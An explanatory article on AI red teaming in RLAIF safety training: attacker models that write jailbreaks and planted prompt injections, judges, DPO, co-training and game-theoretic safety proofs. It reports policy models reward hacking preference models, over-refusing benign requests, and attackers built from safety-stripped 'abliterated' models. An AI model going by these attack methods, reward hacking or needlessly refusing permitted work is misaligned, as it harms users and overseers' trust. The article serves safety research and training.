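# Using AI red teaming to improve harmlessness during reinforcement learning from AI feedback

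## Harmlessness training, AI feedback and red teaming

Developers train language models to decline harmful requests and to avoid abusive or dangerous answers. Part of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a scoring model rates the answer, and the training algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the ratings are derived from another language model's judgements instead of people's. With AI red teaming, a language model also writes prompts designed to provoke the answers developers want to train away, so that training concentrates on requests where the model being trained still fails.

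The *policy model* is the model being trained. An *attacker model* writes prompts meant to make the policy model misbehave. A *judge* is the model or classifier that decides whether an answer is harmful, or which of two answers is better.

### Harmlessness and its conflict with helpfulness

Much of the vocabulary comes from papers that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) deliberately left harmlessness undefined. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, applied their own sense of the word as they tried to get the model to use toxic language or help with a harmful aim, such as planning a bank robbery. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) counted an answer as harmful if it harmed the user or helped the user achieve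 harmful aims.

The open definition affected the data. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on the better answer only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the published dataset, sorted the workers' attack prompts into ten topics, including racist language, theft, drugs and privacy. Another topic, "irrelevant", contained prompts that were unlikely to provoke anything harmful, such as a question about whether time flows only forward.

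Harmlessness also conflicted with helpfulness. A model that obeys every request will obey harmful ones, but answering "I don't know" to everything would make it useless. Bai and colleagues found that scoring models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. Some of their early policy models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who had expressed mild displeasure. The researchers attributed this to a flat refusal already earning a very good harmlessness score and being easier to learn than helpfulness, because the model only has to recognise harmful requests.

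The data collection method made this worse. At each turn, workers picked the *more* harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. The data therefore contained plenty of bad behaviour but few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests after the first turn. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem, and larger scoring models handled the mixture better, but the problem remains. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that a scoring model trained on both goals does not consistently come close to models trained on one.

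### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that RLAIF modifies. It starts with a prompt and two answers from a model. A person chooses between the answers. Thousands of such choices go into training a *preference model*, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$:

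$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(x,B)-r(x,A)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. It depends only on the difference between two scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

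The preference model then stands in for the people. The policy model writes an answer to each prompt, the preference model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy model towards answers with higher scores. Bai and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy model, $\pi_0$ is the same model before reinforcement learning, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of its answers have drifted. The penalty discourages the policy model from producing odd text that happens to score well. They set $\lambda$ to 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was tiny, under 0.1, and they suspected that they could have dropped it.

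The penalty still addresses a real danger. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained policy models against only one of them. The two preference models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores than the one held back. The policy models had begun to exploit quirks of the preference model they were trained against, a mild case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

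### Letting a model make the comparisons

*Constitutional AI* replaced human comparisons with AI feedback for harmlessness but kept them for helpfulness. In a preliminary stage without reinforcement learning, a model trained only to be helpful answered attack prompts, criticised its own answers against a written principle, and rewrote them. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

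In the RLAIF stage, that model produced two answers to each attack prompt. A separate model, the judge, received the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and the two answers as options A and B. One principle asked for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities that the judge gave to "A" and "B" as the training target, so the preference model learned an 80–20 preference as 80–20 rather than as a certainty. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it nearly always gave one option a probability close to 100%. The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the policy model learned more extreme responses. Once the labels were made, training proceeded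 as in ordinary RLHF.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing human preferences, $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, with AI preferences, $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. The trained model therefore depends on how well the AI preferences match human judgement and how their biases affect training.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels, and the new models almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison slightly favours the AI labels, because the researchers told the workers in these tests to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The older human labels came from workers without this instruction, who had probably rewarded evasion. Too much training also made the models reply harshly or attach stock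 phrases of reassurance to most answers. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that explains itself partly because they hoped to scale up automated red teaming later, and expected that intensive harmlessness training would otherwise produce a model that simply refuses to help.

AI labels are also cheaper than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.06 for an AI comparison and $0.67 for a human one, excluding costs such as annotator training. The gap has since widened. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts a human comparison at $1 or more as of 2026, and an AI one at less than a cent. An attacker model can produce prompts far faster than people can label the answers, so this price difference does much to make AI red teaming practical during training.

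The 2022 method is no longer used, but AI feedback still is. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Claude models use a much longer constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, both of which can be used to train later models. Anthropic also still engages crowdworkers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its September 2026 system card, a report published with a model's release. How much reinforcement learning contributes to safety varies by developer. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2026 that most safety-relevant properties of their Gemini models seem to come from earlier training stages.

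### Labels and prompts

AI feedback and AI red teaming act on different parts of the same objective. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy model $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The objective is the average score of the policy model's answers to prompts $x$ drawn from the collection $D$, minus the penalty for drift. AI feedback changes $r$ by supplying the labels used to train the preference model, while AI red teaming changes $D$ by supplying the prompts. A developer can adopt either without the other. *Constitutional AI* took its harmlessness labels from a model, while its attack prompts came from people and from a model imitating them.

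Good labels alone are not enough, because a type of attack that never occurs in $D$ contributes nothing to the average in the formula. The policy model could give a harmful answer to every such attack and lose no reward, however accurate the judge. Any resistance it has to these attacks must carry over from training on other prompts. Training on many ingenious attacks with a poor judge is just as serious a problem, because it will reward the wrong answers. The choice of attacks and the accuracy of the judge are also not fully separate, because the preference model learned from comparisons on particular prompts and a new type of attack may produce answers unlike any it has scored before.

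In 2022, Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data for reinforcement learning, plus another 369,000 written by a large language model. They generated these by showing the model about ten good human examples at a time and asking for more. This method produces prompts similar to the examples, but it doesn't favour prompts that the policy model handles badly, as an attacker model is meant to do.

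### Red teaming and how to measure it

*Red teaming* means trying to make a model behave badly in order to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a process in which testers probe a model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and developers then update the model to fix the problems.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. A *prompt injection* is an instruction meant to override a higher-priority one. Attackers often hide it in a web page, email or file that the model reads, so the victim may be a user who only asked for a summary of an email.

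The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that draw a harmful answer. These two versions can differ widely. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful goals and succeeds once on each of 50 goals, the rate is 5% per attack and 50% per goal. A low rate also proves little by itself, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. Developers therefore also track *over-refusal*, which Anthropic defines in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as refusing to respond to benign prompts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model likewise covers jailbreaks, prompt injections and unnecessary refusals.

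### Attacks written by crowdworkers

In the 2022 work, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 workers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to write prompts by hand, and collected 38,961 attacks. Each worker briefly described the planned attack, then held an open-ended conversation with a model, usually of one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two answers and chose the more harmful. Seeing two answers doubled the chances of catching a bad one, and the choices provided the comparisons for the preference model. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

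About 35% of attacks succeeded by these ratings, but raters did not consistently agree on which ones had. Three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks. The researchers measured agreement among the reviewers and the original worker with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the full rating scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

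Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. The researchers estimated that crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 in total, or at least $1.50 an attack, and that engineering and computing raised the cost at least tenfold. Because pay was by the task, some workers reused one template for insults and changed a word or two each time, and about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. The dataset contained no attempts to obtain malicious code and none of the role-play attacks that Anthropic's own staff found effective.

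The work exposed people to unpleasant material, so the researchers consulted content moderation professionals on how to limit the harm. The researchers warned workers about what they might read, let them choose their own topics, and encouraged them to take breaks. Reviewers, who had to read other people's attacks, could preview a conversation and skip it, and shared a chat channel with the research staff. In a survey, the reviewers' average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and several wrote that they enjoyed the task. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the survey was optional and drew 49 responses from only 15 people.

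Human red teaming also lagged behind the model as it changed. Of the 38,961 attacks, 17,739 targeted a single large model that had only been prompted to behave well, and 7,871 targeted models trained with RLHF. Bai and colleagues sent newly trained models back to the crowdworkers about once a week for roughly five weeks. The new data included 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness but none from red teaming.

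## How an AI attacker supplies prompts to the training loop

Unlike crowdworkers, an attacker model can quickly write new attacks whenever the policy model changes. In the usual design, developers give the attacker model a set of plain requests to rewrite as attacks. The policy model answers the attacks, a judge compares the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy model. Some designs also adjust the attacker model.

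### One cycle, step by step

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a training system developed at Meta that has all of these parts. One cycle runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of *seed prompts*, which are plain requests labelled harmful or harmless. They come from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of machine-written prompts.
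2. The attacker model receives a seed with its label and rewrites it in two ways. For a harmful seed, its instructions ask for a version that the policy model is more likely to answer. For a harmless seed, they ask for a version that the policy model is more likely to refuse.
3. The judge checks each rewrite for *faithfulness*, meaning whether it keeps the intent of its seed. Unfaithful rewrites never reach the policy model.
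4. The policy model writes two answers to each faithful rewrite. It sees only the rewrite, as it would see a user's message, so it has to infer from the wording whether the request is harmful. One seed can yield two attacks and four answers.
5. The judge picks the better of the two answers to each attack. If the seed was harmless, the more helpful answer wins. If the seed was harmful, the better *deflection* wins, which is an answer that engages with the user and offers safe, related information without supplying what the seed asked for.
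6. The judge then compares the two attacks by looking at the better answer to each. For a harmful seed, the attack that drew more compliance wins. A faithful rewrite always beats an unfaithful one.
7. The training algorithm updates both models, each on its own pairs of winners and losers.

In steps 5 and 6, the judge reads the seed, not the rewrite, so it decides whether an answer serves the original request without seeing the disguise.

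Generating the extra attacks and answers takes a lot of computing. Paulus and colleagues ran AdvGame on 16 processors, using eight only to generate this text and the other eight for training. They generated the text with copies of the two models whose weights were running averages over recent training steps, because this made training more stable.

Some designs score answers individually instead of comparing pairs. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both the attacker and the policy model. The policy role writes one answer to each attack. A classifier labels whether the attack was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal, and a formula turns these labels into a score. The algorithm compares each score with the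 batch average for the same role. Other algorithms sample several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average.

### Harmless requests in disguise

If every prompt in the loop were harmful, the policy model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues therefore call harmless seeds critical to their design. They match harmless seeds closely to harmful ones. For example, one harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart asks for a program that reads public ones.

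The attacker model disguises harmless seeds as well as harmful ones. Jailbreaks often share a style, with long set-ups, fictional frames or professional pretexts. If every training prompt in that style were harmful, the policy model could learn to refuse based on style alone, even if the training set also included plain harmless requests. It would then refuse novelists and security researchers too. Liu and colleagues divide their training prompts into four equal parts: plain harmful, disguised harmful, plain harmless and disguised harmless. Half of the prompts are harmful whether or not they are disguised, so a disguise doesn't indicate whether the policy model should refuse.

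This only works if the attacker model disguises both kinds equally well. Making an innocent request look suspicious enough to draw a refusal is hard, and Paulus and colleagues attribute over-refusal in one of their trained models to a weak attacker. They also distinguish two types of over-refusal, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. The first is triggered by alarming words, as when a user asks how to kill a process on a Linux computer, and the second by the structure of a jailbreak.

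Training against prompt injection uses an ordinary task in place of the harmless seed. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that plants instructions in emails, web pages, files and the output of software tools. The defending models earn reward for resisting the planted instruction and for completing the user's original task. A model that ignored every email would resist all injections hidden in emails, but would fail any task that required reading one.

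The faithfulness check guards against wrong labels. AdvGame's judge uses the seed's label to decide what counts as a good answer, and that label stays the same however the attacker rewrites the seed. Suppose the attacker turns a request for bomb-making instructions into a question about the history of mining. The right response is now a helpful answer, but the prompt is still labeled harmful, so training would push the policy model to dodge a harmless question. If the attacker turned a harmless seed into a dangerous request, training would push the policy model to comply.

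How strictly a rewrite should be checked against its seed depends on the direction of the error. AdvGame instructs the attacker to rewrite a harmful seed so that any answer to the rewrite also answers the seed. The rewrite can therefore add to the seed's request but not drop any of it. For a harmless seed, an answer to the seed must also answer the rewrite, which keeps the attacker from adding a harmful request. Self-RedTeam has a looser check. Its attacker gains reward if the classifier puts the rewrite in the same category as the seed, harmful or harmless, and loses reward otherwise, so a rewrite that replaced one crime with another would pass.

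An adversarial goal can also change before the attacker model starts work. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to expand short descriptions of adversarial goals into detailed instructions for the attacker. For some test goals, this step changed the details so much that the attacker worked toward a different goal from the one the researchers were measuring, and no attack succeeded by the original definition.

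### What training learns from a pair of answers

A comparison carries information about safety only if the two answers differ in safety. Suppose that the policy model answers a given attack harmfully with probability $p$, and that its two answers are independent. The chance that one is harmful and the other safe is

$$2p(1-p)$$

The table applies this formula to 10,000 prompts and also gives the number of prompts for which a group of eight answers would contain at least one harmful and one safe answer. The author calculated these figures rather than measuring them in an experiment.

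| Chance of a harmful answer, $p$ | Pairs that differ in safety | Groups of eight with both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 773 |
| 0.3 | 4,200 | 9,423 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 9,922 |
| 0.9 | 1,800 | 5,695 |

A developer who generates 20,000 answers to prompts that almost never work gets about 20 useful pairs. An attacker model that raises $p$ to 0.3 produces about 210 times as many from the same number of answers. Larger groups help, but they take more compute to generate and cannot make up the difference. This is the main practical argument for using an attacker model in preference-based training.

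The formula also implies that the most informative attack works half the time. An attack that always succeeds produces two harmful answers, so it is as useless for this purpose as one that always fails. A developer therefore has to consider $p$ for each prompt, not only the average. If 30% of attacks always worked and the other 70% never did, the average would still be 0.3, but no pair would differ in safety.

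A pair of safe answers can still teach other qualities. AdvGame's 0-to-10 scoring guide for harmful seeds gives a direct answer at most 2, a plain refusal 3 to 5, and an excellent deflection 8 or more. Comparing a refusal with a good deflection is therefore useful, though it teaches the policy model how to decline rather than whether to. Two harmful answers may likewise differ in how much dangerous detail they give.

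The next step is to turn the judge's choice into a change in the model. AdvGame's main version uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO needs no separate preference model. It starts from the same objective as ordinary RLHF, with the weight of the drift penalty now written $\beta$. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

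$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the initial model's probabilities, multiplies up the answers with high rewards, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is impossible to compute in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another answer to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. Putting the model in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the loss for a pair in which the judge preferred $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser):

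$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta g), \qquad g = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. The log-ratio gap $g$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the winner and away from the loser.

The following numbers are again the author's arithmetic. Before training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_0$, so $g = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $g$ rises to 3, the odds of the winner against the loser are about 20 times what they were at the start ($e^3 \approx 20$). With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in AdvGame, $\beta g$ is then 0.3, $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, and the loss is about 0.55. Under the formula, the model's confidence in the judge's choice is still only 57%, so the loss can still fall a long way.

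The update changes the model's weights to widen the gap. If the winner was a safe answer and the loser a harmful one, the harmful answer becomes less likely relative to the safe one for this attack and, if the training generalizes, for similar attacks. The strength of the update is proportional to $\beta(1-\sigma(\beta g))$. This expression is 0.050 at the start, 0.043 at $g = 3$ and about 0.005 at $g = 30$, so pairs that the model has already learned have less and less effect on the weights. Because the loss depends only on the gap, an update can lower the probability of both answers, as long as the loser's falls faster.

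AdvGame trains the attacker model with the same formula, using the seed in place of the prompt and the two rewrites in place of the two answers.

### Ways to obtain an attacker

Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind tried four methods of generating attack prompts in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), and later systems mostly build on these methods. The team used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, both as the attacker and as the basis for the target chatbot.

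The simplest method is to prompt a model without examples. The researchers had Gopher continue a numbered list of questions to ask someone and collected 500,000 questions. The only validity check was for a question mark. A classifier flagged the chatbot's reply as offensive for 18,444 questions, or 3.7%. This rate is low, but the questions were easy to produce and supplied material for the other methods.

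The attacker can also be prompted with examples. Perez and colleagues put five earlier questions into each prompt, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. On any one draw, a question whose reply the classifier had rated 90% likely to be offensive was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one rated 10%. *Fine-tuning*, or further training on chosen examples, instead changes the attacker's weights. They fine-tuned Gopher on the successful questions, but made only one pass over the data so that its questions would keep some variety.

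The fourth method, reinforcement learning, rewards the attacker directly for the harmfulness of the replies it gets. The researchers started from the fine-tuned attacker and gave a fixed penalty for any text without a question mark. They also penalised drift from the starting model, because otherwise the attacker tends to repeat a single question that works, an extreme case of *mode collapse*. A weaker drift penalty gives more successful attacks but less variety.

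Recent attackers get much more detailed instructions. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) gives the attacker worked examples and requires it to state a strategy before it writes the attack. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA combined each adversarial goal with a specific instance of it and a type of disguise, such as asking in a less common language. This gave them 36,220 different instructions for training. They trained their attacker by reinforcement learning with three possible rewards: −0.2 for output that contained no usable attack, 0 for an attack that failed and 1 for one that succeeded. Much of the variety therefore came from the instructions, and the attacker only had to learn to carry them out well.

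Seeds also limit what an attacker can find. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoRed* that rewritten prompts stay close in meaning to their seeds. They instead gave their attacker descriptions of fictional people and asked for harmful requests written from each person's perspective. But this leaves no seed to check the attack against, and a developer who wants disguised harmless prompts has to get them elsewhere.

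An attacker can also try its prompts on the policy model before choosing one. OpenAI's GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and revises its attack, much as a human red teamer does. This lets it exploit weaknesses that appear only in the target model's responses, but each attempt requires the target to generate another response. AdvGame's attacker writes its prompt in a single attempt, and anything it has learned about the policy model's weaknesses comes from earlier updates to its own weights.

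AutoRed predicts how well most prompts will work instead of testing them on models. Diao and colleagues first ran a small batch of prompts against six small models and counted how many models gave a harmful answer to each. They then trained a *verifier* model to predict this count from the prompt alone. High-scoring prompts go into the collection, and low-scoring ones go back to the attacker for rewriting. This takes less compute, but the scores reflect the weaknesses those six models had when they were tested. A policy model in training may have different weaknesses, and it will lose some of them as training continues.

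### Attackers that refuse to attack

Developers train most chat models to refuse the requests that an attacker model has to write. Liu and colleagues sampled attacks from the second half of their training runs to measure how often the attacker refused. The rate depended heavily on the model. The attacker based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 1,144 of 4,527 times, or about 25%, while attackers based on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused at most 0.11% of the time.

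When the attacker refuses to write a prompt, it wastes a seed and may also skew the training data. The attacker probably refuses the most serious requests most often, in which case the policy model will get the least training on them.

The easiest solution is to choose an attacker that rarely refuses. Diao and colleagues picked Mistral Large because it followed instructions well and had weaker safety training. Paulus and colleagues used an ordinary Qwen model to attack Qwen, but for Llama they switched to an "abliterated" copy, one with its safety guardrails removed. They also used an abliterated model as the judge in the Llama experiments.

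Reinforcement learning can also turn a safety-trained model into an attacker, as Padmakumar and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. Their reward rule gives the lowest reward to a refusal that contains no attack, so training discourages such refusals. A developer therefore doesn't always need an uncensored model as the attacker. The result may not extend to models that refuse more, though, since the older Qwen models in Liu and colleagues' tests hardly refused.

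Another proposal builds the attacker into the policy model. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) notes that most red-teaming systems rely on outside agents or separate unaligned models, which adds complexity and cost. The paper suggests giving the model a harmful mode that developers could switch on to generate attacks in a controlled way.

Researchers disagree about whether one model should be both the attacker and the policy model. Liu and colleagues chose a single model because it needs less memory and can expose its own blind spots. But what the model learns in one role can affect its behavior in the other. Their abliterated Llama refused almost nothing at first, but after training it refused to write roughly 7% of attacks, probably because learning to refuse as the policy model also made it refuse as the attacker. Paulus and colleagues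 object that a model that writes harmful attacks when given the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a policy model. Liu and colleagues accept that their trained models need further protection, and recommend safety classifiers and restricted downloads. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that outsiders cannot access its attack skills.

### When the attacks are written

Developers can have all the attacks written before training starts, alternate between writing and training, or train both models together.

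The simplest schedule is to write a pool of prompts before training starts. The machine-written prompts that Anthropic used in 2022 formed such a pool, and AutoRed produces another. People can inspect a pool, remove bad prompts and reuse the rest to train several models. But a pool becomes less useful as the policy model improves. By the arithmetic above, if the policy model's chance of a harmful answer falls from 0.3 to 0.01 during training, the number of useful pairs per 10,000 prompts falls from 4,200 to 198. More training on the pool would then do little to improve safety, even if the policy model is still vulnerable to attacks missing from the pool.

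To renew the supply of prompts, the developer trains an attacker against the current policy model, trains the policy model on the resulting attacks, and repeats. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a system in which each round begins with a sample of existing unsafe prompts. One model expands this sample, and a filter keeps only new prompts whose wording differs enough from earlier ones. A second model then hides the prompts' intent before training on preferences for safety and helpfulness begins. Paulus and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Wang and colleagues in which either the attacker or the policy model stays frozen while the other trains. That system runs for two rounds and retrains the policy model from scratch in each.

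Within a round, however, one side is always out of date. Liu and colleagues argue that the attacker becomes too specialised in beating an old policy model, while the policy model learns to resist old attacks. Shorter rounds reduce this delay. *Co-training* goes further and updates both models together, each against the other's current version. AdvGame and Self-RedTeam both use co-training.

Co-training takes longer than training on a fixed pool, but the difference can be modest. Self-RedTeam's basic version took 44–48% longer than training the same model on fixed prompts. This is roughly as expected, because half of the seeds go through the attacker role and each of those adds an extra piece of text to learn from. Using two separate models would also require more memory. Each attack in co-training is new, so nobody can review the full set before the policy model learns from it.

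Developers can combine the schedules. OpenAI co-trained GPT-Red with varied defending models, rewarding it only for a "valid failure" under each scenario's rules for what the attacker could control and what counted as success. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to generate prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, as it had done with earlier versions of the attacker for each production model since GPT-5.3. For the released models, this amounts to alternating rounds, with a new attacker for each release.

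## What game theory promises and on what conditions

Co-training rests on an idea from game theory. If the attacker model and the policy model keep adapting to each other until neither can gain by changing, the policy model should have no weakness left that the attacker can use. Liu and colleagues proved this as a theorem for Self-RedTeam, but only for an idealised game, and real training departs from that game in several ways. Researchers also disagree about which game the two models should play.

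### The game and its scores

The attacker model $\rho$ moves first and writes a prompt $x$. The policy model $\pi$ reads the prompt and writes an answer $y$. The judge then gives the pair a score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1, which the policy model learns to raise and the attacker learns to lower:

$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The game is *zero-sum*, because whatever one player gains, the other loses. In the idealised version, an unsafe answer scores −1, a bare refusal scores 0, and a safe, useful answer can score more than 0.

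Liu and colleagues build the training score from two parts. The policy model gains $h$ for an answer that the classifier labels harmless and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $f$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses $f$ for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one. The attacker gets the same amounts with the signs reversed, so it can win by drawing either harmful content or a refusal of a harmless prompt. The table shows the sum of the two parts.

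| Prompt | Answer | Policy model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $h+f$ |
| Harmful | Safe reply that is not a refusal | $h-f$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-h-f$ |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | $h+f$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $h-f$ |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | $f-h$ |

Two other rewards are not zero-sum. Both roles earn a reward for keeping their private reasoning separate from the text they pass on, and the attacker earns another for staying faithful to its seed.

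### From equilibrium to safety

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. According to the theorem, at any Nash equilibrium of the idealised game, the policy model's answer to every possible prompt scores at least 0, which means that the judge rates it safe. This includes prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction:

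1. Suppose the two models are at equilibrium, but some prompt $x_0$ draws an unsafe answer, which scores −1.
2. The attacker could switch to sending only $x_0$, which would bring the average score down to −1. At equilibrium no switch helps the attacker, so the average must already be −1.
3. The policy model could switch to refusing everything, which would raise the average to at least 0.
4. The policy model would therefore gain by changing, so the models were not at equilibrium after all. No such prompt can exist.

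This argument works if the policy model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. But language models usually sample their answers, in which case the argument limits only the average score for each prompt. Suppose a prompt draws an unsafe answer, worth -1, 10% of the time and an answer worth 0.5 the rest of the time. The average is 0.35, so the prompt passes even though one answer in ten is unsafe.

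*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by using a stricter kind of equilibrium. In a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, the policy model must give a best possible answer to every prompt, whether or not the attacker ever sends it. For any prompt, a refusal scores at least 0, so the best available score is at least 0. If the policy model sometimes gave an answer that scored below the best, it could raise its average score on that prompt by always giving a best answer. Every answer it might give must therefore have the best score, and so be safe. The policy model in the 10% example fails this requirement.

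Wen and colleagues call their game sequential and Self-RedTeam's simultaneous, but in both games the policy model sees the prompt before it answers. The important difference is therefore the choice of equilibrium.

The proof of the stricter result never uses the attacker, so that result is also less informative than it looks. It assumes that the policy model answers every prompt as well as possible and that a safe refusal is always available, and safety follows almost immediately from those assumptions. The hard part is getting a model to answer every prompt that well. An attacker helps in practice by finding prompts where the policy model still falls short, but neither theorem measures how quickly or completely it finds them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models. Their training approximates it by freezing one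 model while the other learns, then swapping.

### Where training departs from the theorem

In both theorems, "safe" means that the judge's score is not negative. If the judge scores some type of harmful answer as safe, a policy model at equilibrium may give that answer every time. The attacker won't expose the mistake, because it gets no reward for answers the judge scores as safe. Longer training therefore doesn't correct this kind of mistake, even if both models play perfectly.

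The training rewards in the table fit the theorem only if harm counts for more than refusal. A harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores $f-h$. If $f=h$, the score is 0, so the answer counts as safe under the theorem's definition. MAGIC's rewards have the same structure, so the same condition applies.

The theorem covers only safety, so a policy model that refuses everything satisfies its conclusion without any training against attacks. Any protection against over-refusal has to come from the other rewards. These rewards do not fully protect the quality of ordinary conversation, so Liu and colleagues optionally add training on examples of good answers.

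In an appendix, they treat the extra rewards as limits on the strategies each player may use. The attacker must follow the required format and remain able to write harmless prompts, while the policy model must follow its own format and must not refuse harmless requests. They argue that the theorem applies unchanged to this restricted game.

This argument has a problem in step 3 of the proof, where the policy model switches to refusing everything, which the restricted game forbids. One could repair the proof by having the model switch instead to a policy that refuses harmful prompts and answers all others safely. Such a policy exists in theory, but a model can follow it only if it can tell a disguised harmful request from a disguised harmless one, and the attacker is trained to target this ability.

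Restrictions on the attacker also weaken the guarantee. Step 2 needs an attacker that can send any prompt. In practice, the attacker rewrites seeds from a fixed dataset, loses reward for changing their intent, and is penalized for drifting from its starting model. It may never try a harmful request unlike any of its seeds, or one in a style that its starting model would almost never produce. At best, the policy model is safe against attackers under the same restrictions. Paulus and colleagues accept a similar limit for AdvGame. They keep both models close to readable text because this makes the search manageable, and suggest leaving attacks made of unreadable strings to a separate filter.

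Training penalises violations of the restrictions, with a weight $\lambda$, rather than strictly enforcing them. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the penalised game becomes the restricted one. Liu and colleagues cite standard results that bound how far the solution can be from the true equilibrium when $\lambda$ is large but finite, but they do not calculate this distance for their trained models.

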